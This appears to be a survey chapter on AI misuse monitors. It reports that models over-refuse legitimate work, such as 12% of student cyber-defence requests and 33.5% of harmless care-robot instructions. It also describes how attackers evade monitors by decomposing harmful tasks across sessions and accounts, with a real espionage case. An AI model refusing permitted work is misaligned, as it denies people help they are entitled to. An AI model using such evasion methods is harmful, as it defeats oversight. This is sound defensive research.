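Berlin and Swanda argue that both labels are needed because operators differ in what they act on. A consumer chatbot may only need to block harmful content, since asking for it may not break any rule. A business may want a record of every attempt, including those the model refused. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the conversations that end in a refusal would get the intent label but not the content label.

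The remark about Dana's handwriting could be content without intent if the manager asked an innocent question and the assistant volunteered the hint. But the monitor would record it as content only if its definition of content covered implied results.

Berlin and Swanda write a long specification for each category of harm, and the one for harassment is over 300 lines. When three people and three language models applied the specification for nonviolent crime, the people disagreed about intent in 30% of conversations and the models in 8%. On real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 cases with a one-paragraph definition, and in 0.4 with the full specification. This agreement shows that the models apply the rules in the same way, but they could still be making the same mistakes.

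### Training a monitor to state the goal

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested whether training on descriptions of users' goals improves a safety classifier. They started from WildGuardMix, an existing set of safety prompts, and kept the difficult ones, which a set of classifiers had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Annotators wrote a sentence about what each user wanted and labeled the prompt safe or harmful, producing 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. Their labels matched the original labels for only 72% of the prompts, so people also find these cases hard to judge.

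The researchers compared classifiers by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives average F1 on five safety benchmarks.

| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without further training | 0.749 |
| Llama trained to write the annotated goal and label | 0.792 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B, the best existing guard tested | 0.809 |
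| GPT-5.4 without further training | 0.815 |
| Llama rewarded for the right label | 0.818 |
| Llama rewarded for the right label and an accurate goal | 0.836 |

Both rewarded models had to state the user's goal, so the 0.018 difference between them measures the benefit of rewarding an accurate goal, not of stating one. The extra reward raised scores on three benchmarks and lowered them on two. Another method trained the model to prefer the annotators' goals to wrong ones. Its selected run scored 0.812, but that overstates the gain, since ten runs averaged 0.795 and the starting model scored 0.792.

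The model trained simply to write the goal and label often repeated the user's pretext as the goal. On one benchmark, 69% of its errors were harmful prompts that it labeled safe, often for this reason. If the manager claimed to be auditing the exam for fairness, such a monitor might write "the user wants to audit the exam" and approve the request. On real chatbot conversations, the model often flagged harmless prompts that contained alarming words. It sometimes stated the goal correctly but chose the wrong label. Together, the other training methods corrected about 70% of its errors, but the remaining errors included dual-use requests.

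*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, with a training set of 811,897 prompts and responses, each labelled with an intent, a category of risk and a safety verdict. The guard, a model with 4 billion parameters, learns to produce the three labels in that order. Some training examples include written reasoning, but the finished guard outputs only the labels, which keeps it fast. Its average F1 across 17 benchmarks was 0.878, compared with 0.858 for Qwen3Guard 8B, a model twice its size.

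Intent labels contributed little of this improvement. Adding them to otherwise identical training raised F1 from 0.851 to 0.856, and most of the improvement on prompts came from a single benchmark. Much of the later gain came from training on pairs of the model's own correct and incorrect answers. One likely reason the intent labels helped so little is that they largely repeat the safety verdict instead of describing the user's purpose. The three options are normal, risky and attack, where "risky" means unsafe content without an attack technique.

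F1 also doesn't show the false positive rate. Suppose a monitor is tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and flags 420 of the harmful prompts and 80 (16%) of the harmless ones. Its F1 would be 0.84, close to the best result in the table, despite the many false positives. Ferrao and colleagues tested only single prompts. Liu and colleagues tested prompts and responses but report no separate results for multi-turn conversations or decomposed requests. So neither study shows whether an intent-aware monitor would recognize the purpose behind the two averages.

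### Reasoning about what the asker could learn

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested requests that together reveal a secret. They created 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold part of the information. In one example, one agent holds customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. A customer named John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, but his claims show no diagnosed heart condition. Someone who questions all three agents can infer that he is worried about his heart, which none of them has on record.

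Qwen3-32B played the attacker and received a correct plan for which agents to ask and what to ask them for. This made the test harder for the defenders, since the attacker did not have to work out how the facts fit together. In the honest versions of the scenarios, the user also combined facts from several agents, but the conclusion was harmless.

In the defense that Patil and colleagues call theory of mind, each agent considers the asker's earlier questions and estimates what the asker already knows. The agent refuses if the questions together seem aimed at a sensitive combination of facts. In the collaborative defense, the agents share their records of the asker's questions and vote on whether to answer, and a single vote to block prevents an answer. For comparison, the researchers also had one agent vote several times without consulting the others.

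The table shows how often the attacker failed to learn the secret ("stopped") and how often the honest user got the right answer ("honest").

| Defense | Qwen3-32B, stopped | Honest | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped | Honest | GPT-5, stopped | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31% | 69% | 34% | 66% | 71% | 64% |
| Plus list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 30% | 64% | 39% | 74% | 92% | 64% |
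| Theory of mind | 89% | 57% | 97% | 53% | 94% | 62% |
| One agent voting several times | 97% | 57% | 93% | 61% | 81% | 66% |
| Agents consulting each other | 87% | 70% | 90% | 70% | 88% | 66% |

With Qwen and Gemini, attackers and honest users succeeded equally often in the first row, so the failed attacks there were probably due to ordinary mistakes. Theory of mind cut the attacker's success rate from 69% to 11% with Qwen and from 66% to 3% with Gemini, but honest users' success also fell, by 12 and 13 points. Consultation let a few more attacks through and did not reduce honest use. GPT-5 stopped 92% of attacks once it had the list and the past questions, so telling it to reason about the asker added little. With 119 scenarios, differences of a few points could be chance.

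These defenses depended on knowing in advance which combinations of facts were sensitive. The instructions for the theory-of-mind defense said that gathering some of the listed facts was acceptable but gathering all or most of them was risky. In effect, the agents checked what the asker could work out, much like the audit expert for databases, and did not have to determine why the asker wanted it. The honest users asked for other combinations, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to someone with a legitimate need for a sensitive one.

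### When the same words have two purposes

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs each of its queries with a benign and a malicious motive. One query is "How can I check someone's academic achievements?", which an employer might ask to verify a degree and a stalker might ask to learn about a victim. The query doesn't include the motive, so a monitor given only the query cannot distinguish the employer from the stalker.

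A request is evidence of an attack only if attackers are more likely than honest users to send it. If both are equally likely to send it, the monitor's estimate of the probability of an attack doesn't change. A monitor that starts at 0.001 stays there, as does one that starts at 0.20, so the two could follow the same rules perfectly and still differ on whether to flag the request.

Berlin and Swanda found disagreements of this kind even with their long specifications. Three leading models still disagreed 191 times on the ChatGPT conversations. Most of the sampled cases were ambiguous, and a human reviewer could settle them only by assuming how suspicious to be of the user. Telling the models to be more or less cautious did not settle these cases, because the models interpreted the same level of caution differently.

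The rest of the conversation can help a monitor judge a user's purpose if an attacker's other messages differ from an honest user's. But if the attacker can make those messages look ordinary too, there is a limit to how well the monitor can distinguish the attacker from honest users who make matching requests. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped several scientists from using Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons, but said it could not determine whether their purpose was legitimate.

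### Who bears the errors

If a monitor can't distinguish an attacker from an honest user, it has to treat them alike. Refusing both stops the attacker but also blocks the honest user, and the honest users most likely to make such requests are people who study the same dangers or treat the harm they cause.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 44% of requests for help securing a system and 34% of requests to analyze malware.

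Explaining the purpose did not reduce refusals. The models refused 22% of prompts that mentioned authorization or the competition and 12% of the others. Some of this gap may exist because students explained themselves more often when a request sounded dangerous. When the researchers removed the explanations from refused prompts, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 22% to 14%, although some prompts might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

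A monitor can be right to distrust such explanations, since an attacker can make the same claim just as easily. If attackers claim authorization more often than honest users do, the claim is evidence of an attack. A verified role is better evidence of authorization than a typed claim. The company could check its own records to see whether the person asking for averages is an analyst.

In biology, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that refusals of routine tasks hinder legitimate research. Refusal rates vary widely between providers, which suggests that providers disagree on how much research value to give up for safety. *BioTIER* (2026) describes the boundary between dangerous and beneficial biological knowledge as exceptionally narrow.

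Some errors are avoidable, however. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models that gave instructions to a robot caring for patients. On average, they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Models that refused more harmless instructions were not noticeably better at rejecting harmful ones (the rank correlation was −0.10). Better judgment can reduce both kinds of error, but only when harmless and harmful instructions differ in their text.

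A monitor could also ask the user to explain their purpose. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) measures whether models become helpful after a user clarifies the honest purpose of a request that sounded harmful. It gives credit only for information that serves this purpose without enabling the harmful one. A model could give this information to anyone without deciding whether to believe them.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

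OpenAI's safe-completion training takes this approach. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. An older model, o3, answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, so anyone could have obtained the details by wording the request neutrally.

Safe-completion training teaches the model to answer fully, to give general guidance without operational detail, or to refuse and suggest alternatives. The policy asks whether an answer would make it materially easier to cause harm. The model then learns from a reward:

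reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.54, so the model learns to give the general answer. The user's intent still matters, because the policy requires the model to refuse even general information if the user clearly states a harmful aim.

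OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, but those models differ in many other ways. On biology prompts, OpenAI's grader rated 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's.

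In the later tests by Uppaal and colleagues, the grader judged 58% of general answers to dual-use prompts unsafe, compared with 19% of answers that helped with a safer task instead. The models chose how to answer, so they may have given general answers to the most dangerous prompts. When the researchers rephrased a dual-use prompt without changing its meaning, a model still gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers in 25% of cases. GPT-5.4 often recognized that it should limit its answer to a prompt it had earlier answered unsafely.

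A general answer does little to protect a secret with only two possible values. If the assistant is not allowed to reveal whether Dana passed an exam, saying "she found parts of the exam difficult" could leak almost as much as saying "she failed".

### Whether general answers add up

Suppose the assistant may describe exam results in general terms but may not reveal a candidate's exact place among 16. Telling the manager that Dana finished in the lower half leaves eight possible places. If each further general answer halves the number of places left, the fourth answer identifies hers. The secret contains four bits of information, and each of these answers reveals one. Repeating that she finished in the lower half would reveal nothing more.

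Several general answers can therefore leak a secret together if they cover different aspects of it. The safe-completion reward does not account for this, since its graders see only the prompt and the final answer. A scoring rule in *WildSEEK* (2026) comes closer to accounting for it. The rule gives an answer zero if it measurably helps a harmful user toward their goal, even if the answer is incomplete. A monitor could apply the same rule to everything the user has received so far, which would catch a series of answers that each reveal too little to matter alone.

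There is little evidence of how much this happens in practice. OpenAI graded each answer separately, and Uppaal and colleagues tested only single prompts. The closest evidence is that GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, raised a weaker model's score on Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses by about 20 points when it answered smaller questions. That experiment doesn't show whether general answers were enough or whether GPT-5 answered the smaller questions in full. It also didn't include a version of GPT-5 trained only to refuse, so it can't show whether safe completions leak more or less than refusals over a long series of questions.

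## Linking requests across sessions and accounts

A monitor can't assess what a series of answers reveals together unless it can link them to the same person. Attackers exploited this in an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's software divided the operation into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, then combined the results from multiple sessions. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them.

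Anthropic's report says the company eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Brown and colleagues describe this as joining evidence from separate sessions, though Anthropic's report doesn't explain how it was done. Anthropic detected the campaign too late to prevent the successful intrusions, and a slower campaign might have gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker it investigated has since adopted the same methods.

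### One record for each account

If an attacker keeps to one account, the service can keep a record of what that account has obtained. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a monitor that does this with checklists. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads the assistant's answers from each session and marks which components they contain, with a 1 for present and a 0 for absent. The account's record combines these marks:

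*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ is the list of marks for the first session, and a component counts as obtained if any session supplied it. The checklist for Dana's exam score might contain the average with her score and the average without it. A session that reveals the first average gives (1, 0), and a later one that reveals the second gives (0, 1). The combined record is then (1, 1), even if there were harmless sessions in between, and the monitor flags the account.

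Magnet's recall was 75% on 336 scenarios, compared with 45% for a monitor that judged each session separately. Most of this gain came from looking across sessions. A simpler detector that kept each user's 20 most suspicious messages, much like the history-based detector in Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, reached 72%. But it was easier to overwhelm. When the researchers repeated one session 25 times, its recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. If half of the scenarios were harmful, Magnet's false positive rate would be about 4%, based on its reported scores.

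Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into components. It also misses the two averages if the manager requests them from different accounts, because each account's record then contains only one.

### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

Brown and colleagues built an online stateful monitor that compares requests from all accounts as they arrive. It processes each request in five steps:

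1. **Score:** a standard monitor reads the request and its conversation and rates how suspicious they are, from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed:** the system converts the conversation into a vector, as an embedding filter does.
3. **Assign:** it compares the vector with the centers of existing clusters of similar conversations. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
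4. **Accumulate:** the cluster stores its suspicious conversations in order of score, without duplicates.
5. **Escalate:** if the request scores fairly high, or the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related ones. It then allows or refuses the request.

Suppose the system escalates when a cluster's five highest scores total at least 2. If five accounts each send a similar request that scores 0.45, the total is 2.25 and the fifth request triggers a review, although none of the five scores is high. Comparing a request with cluster centers takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Few requests reach the final step, so the system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

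Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by mixing attacks into simulated traffic from coding agents and web chats. The table compares the monitor with a standard one that reads one conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Standard monitor | Stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% recall, 2.7% false positives | 81–87% recall, 2.4–3.1% false positives |
| 100 | 55% recall, 1.5% false positives | 66% recall, 1.5% false positives |

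The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In the larger traffic sample, the measured time to detection was 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the standard monitor. This measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so some of the difference comes from the stateful monitor missing fewer campaigns.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, but the table mainly shows both monitors getting worse. The gap between them is 6 to 12 points in the first row and 11 in the second. Real traffic could be much harder. If ten conversations in a million are harmful, there are about 100,000 harmless ones for each harmful one, a thousand times the highest ratio in the test. Even at 100 to one, a false positive rate of 1.5% means the monitor interrupts more harmless conversations than there are harmful ones.

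Six testers with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters then attacked it for two months. They found that differences in vocabulary could scatter related requests across neighboring clusters and delay a review. Ambiguous conversations could also stay in a cluster too long and cause false positives. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of them under different accounts. Brown and colleagues still conclude that the monitor does not solve distributed misuse, since an attacker who works hard to disguise the tasks can hide some of the evidence.

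### Detection without account information

Ordinary embeddings group requests by topic, but the parts of a plan may have no topic in common. Someone organizing a surprise party might ask for a cake recipe in one request and a colleague's working hours in another. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder, a model that turns text into vectors, to place the parts of a harmful plan close to each other and to a statement of the whole plan, and away from harmless requests. TwinGate uses no account names, network addresses or other metadata.

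For each request, TwinGate first uses an ordinary encoder to look for an earlier request with nearly the same meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision. Without this step, many people asking the same harmless question could look like a coordinated attack. If it finds none, TwinGate compares the request with earlier ones using the specially trained encoder and blocks it if any is close enough. The first part of a plan gets through because the system has no earlier part to match it with.

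TwinGate blocked at least one part of about 77% of harmful plans that were not in its training data, and it wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, the first block came at the third request (2.65), after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring two earlier matches instead of one lowered recall to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%. The false positive rate applies to each request, so at 0.2%, someone who sends 20 requests has about a 4% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors are independent.

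In live tests, TwinGate reduced an automated attacker's success rate from 99% to 9%. Attackers that adapted to the defense succeeded at most 18% of the time, and extra attempts did not help them much. Failed attempts gave TwinGate more examples to match against.

TwinGate has to store a lot of traffic. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold about 6 million requests, and a service receiving 1,000 requests per second would fill that space in 100 minutes. TwinGate can merge similar old requests, and it still worked well with room for only a quarter of the traffic. Keeping requests longer would help against slow attacks, but its developers acknowledge that storing them indefinitely conflicts with users' privacy.

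### When the records are identical

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on TwinGate, proved that no monitor with only the service's records can always tell whether someone is combining answers from different accounts. Suppose one account asks the hiring assistant for the average score of all five candidates, and another asks for the average of the four external ones. The manager may be using both accounts to calculate the fifth candidate's score. Or two analysts may each need one average for a report and never compare them. The company's log can contain the same requests, accounts and times in both cases.

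A monitor that sees only this log must treat the two cases alike, so it can't protect Dana from the manager without also refusing an honest analyst. A more capable model would not help, because any summary, risk score or embedding it computes from the log would be the same in both cases. The proof shows only that some attacks can look like honest use, and that a monitor that sees only requests can't always tell them apart.

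The monitor can still block such requests, at a cost to honest users. To stop a harmful task, it only has to block one necessary part, so the cheapest choice is the part that the fewest honest users request. Let *D* be the number of honest requests for that part, added up over all the tasks, and let *B* be the number of honest requests that the monitor may wrongly deny. If nothing in the record distinguishes the attacker and each part gets one attempt, the lowest success rate that the monitor can guarantee for every task is

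attack success = 1 − *B* / *D*

or zero if *B* is larger than *D*. In Sun and colleagues' main collection of 91 tasks and 11,393 matched benign requests, *D* is 1,998. A 1% cap allows about 114 wrongful denials, so even a monitor that understood every request perfectly could only reduce attack success to 1 − 114 / 1,998, or 94%. Stopping every attack would mean denying 17.5% of the matched requests.

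The monitor can do better if honest users return under accounts it has seen before while the attacker uses new ones, because it can then block newcomers. In the most favorable arrangement, this stopped every attack limited to one attempt per part, while denying only 0.8% of matched requests. The advantage disappeared when a blocked user could try again. With 1% of matched requests denied, 37% of attacks succeeded with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

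Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies on the programming tasks in their collection: eight realistic monitors, a baseline with no defense, and a privileged policy with data showing which part each request supplied. None stopped the attacks while wrongly denying at most 1% of matched requests and blocking at most 0.5% of background traffic. In the main test, attacks still succeeded 97.6% of the time against the best policy that met both limits. On task families new to the defenses, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time after one attempt and always after two. The privileged policy could stop every attack, but only by denying 22% of matched requests.

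The ten policies included adaptations of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' monitor, but their results are weak evidence of how well the originals would do. The adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor used a small language model that saw at most 400 characters of each request, and it gave attack requests and matched requests nearly the same scores. The tasks and matched requests were artificial, so the experiment does not measure how often real users need the same things as an attacker. The proof does not depend on any of these choices.

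### Recognizing a request and knowing who gets the answer

The monitors in these tests were often good at recognizing what a request would provide. Five of the eight scores that Sun and colleagues examined separated requests for a necessary part from ordinary traffic, with an area under the curve of about 0.97 or higher. But when the comparison was between an attacker's requests and honest requests for the same part, all eight scores fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, close to guessing. (The researchers first removed a standard opening phrase that had given the honest requests away.)

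The table shows that the earlier monitors did well on a different comparison. For Brown and colleagues, the table gives the result with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

| Monitor | What links the requests | Harmless traffic in the test | Attacks caught | Harmless traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | The account | Real chats and failed attacks | 75% | About 4% of scenarios |
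| Brown and colleagues | Similar content | Coding tasks and web chats | 66% | 1.5% of conversations |
| TwinGate | Learned similarity of purpose | General questions and harmless tasks in parts | 77% | Under 0.2% of requests |
| Best policy within Sun and colleagues' caps | Related requests and a running summary | Requests for the same parts as the attacker's | 2% | 0.6% of matched requests |

In the first three tests, harmless users mostly asked for different things than the attacker did, so the content of their requests helped to distinguish them. In the last test, the only difference was who received the answers, and the monitor had no access to that information. How well a monitor would work in practice therefore depends on how many harmless users need what the attacker needs. Blocking the two averages would disrupt legitimate work if analysts ask for them every day, but if almost nobody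 else wants a particular part, *D* is small and the monitor can block that part with little disruption.

The size of the attack also matters, because a large campaign can change the overall pattern of traffic. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied attackers who use many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy of it. Khilar's monitor looks for accounts whose topics shift together, then compares them with the most coordinated groups of ordinary users in earlier weeks. Three versions of the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of the 17 test weeks, with false alarms about 2% of the time.

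These campaigns made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. When the share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. The monitor also tended to flag honest teams testing the model from several accounts. Campaigns that forward real customers' questions may be impossible to detect this way, because their requests come from ordinary users. Khilar cites one campaign that spread almost 300,000 such requests over 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day.

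### Evidence and controls beyond the requests

The limit applies to what a monitor can learn from requests, so a service can get around it by using other information or by controlling what users do with the answers. The most direct option is to reliably identify which accounts belong to the same person. If the company knew that the manager controlled both accounts, it could treat the two averages as one history. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, devices, login tokens or network addresses, which are harder to spread than usernames. Anthropic used network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure to trace three campaigns run through fraudulent accounts.

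Linking only some of a campaign's accounts can still help. When Khilar gave a monitor 30% of the accounts in a campaign, it could identify 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. This result is optimistic because the monitor knew the size of the campaign and used thresholds chosen with hindsight.

Linking requests can also attribute them to the wrong person. Anthropic describes attackers who used a stolen access key for about three weeks, and their requests would have appeared under the victim's account. People in an office or university may also share a network address, so if the company linked accounts by address, two analysts in the same office could look like one attacker.

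Linking requests more reliably also requires a service to keep more information about who asked what. Many people ask chatbots about their health, legal problems or political views, and a data breach could expose those questions along with the names of the people who asked them. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as one option, which could let people prove that they have only one account without revealing who they are. The service would still need to store each account's requests to recognize a related series, so the credentials would protect names better than the content of conversations.

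A service can also gather evidence by intervening. Khilar simulated slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at randomly chosen times and checking whether the group's work moved to other accounts. The test detected every simulated campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. A test with twelve weekly periods takes about three months. Khilar recommends that a person review any alarm before the service acts on it.

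Charging users to verify each new account limits how often an attacker can start again. At $20 per account, an honest user with one account pays $20, while an attacker who needs 50 pays $1,000. That might stop a curious manager, but a state-sponsored group could easily afford it. Khilar reports that the model-copying Anthropic traced used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which would have cost $480,000 at this price. The fee would also exclude some honest users who can't afford it, and identity checks would exclude people without the right documents. Limiting repeated attempts would cost honest users less money but give them fewer chances to get past a wrongful block.

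Scoped authorization gives each user access only to what their work requires. The company could let analysts request averages for external applicants and let managers request only the average for everyone. The assistant would then refuse the manager's second request without guessing the reason for it. This works well inside a company that knows its employees' roles, although two employees could still share their answers. Scoped authorization is harder to apply to a public chatbot, where a student or independent researcher may have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them. Requiring approval for every sensitive topic would shut many of these users out.

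Controlling how people use outputs works best for agents. A service can run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents the code from affecting other systems, or require approval before the agent sends data elsewhere. The user can still get help, but the service controls what the finished parts can do together. This restricts legitimate users who need to use the code elsewhere. It also offers little protection for information that a person can read, since the company can't stop the manager from doing the subtraction after seeing both averages.
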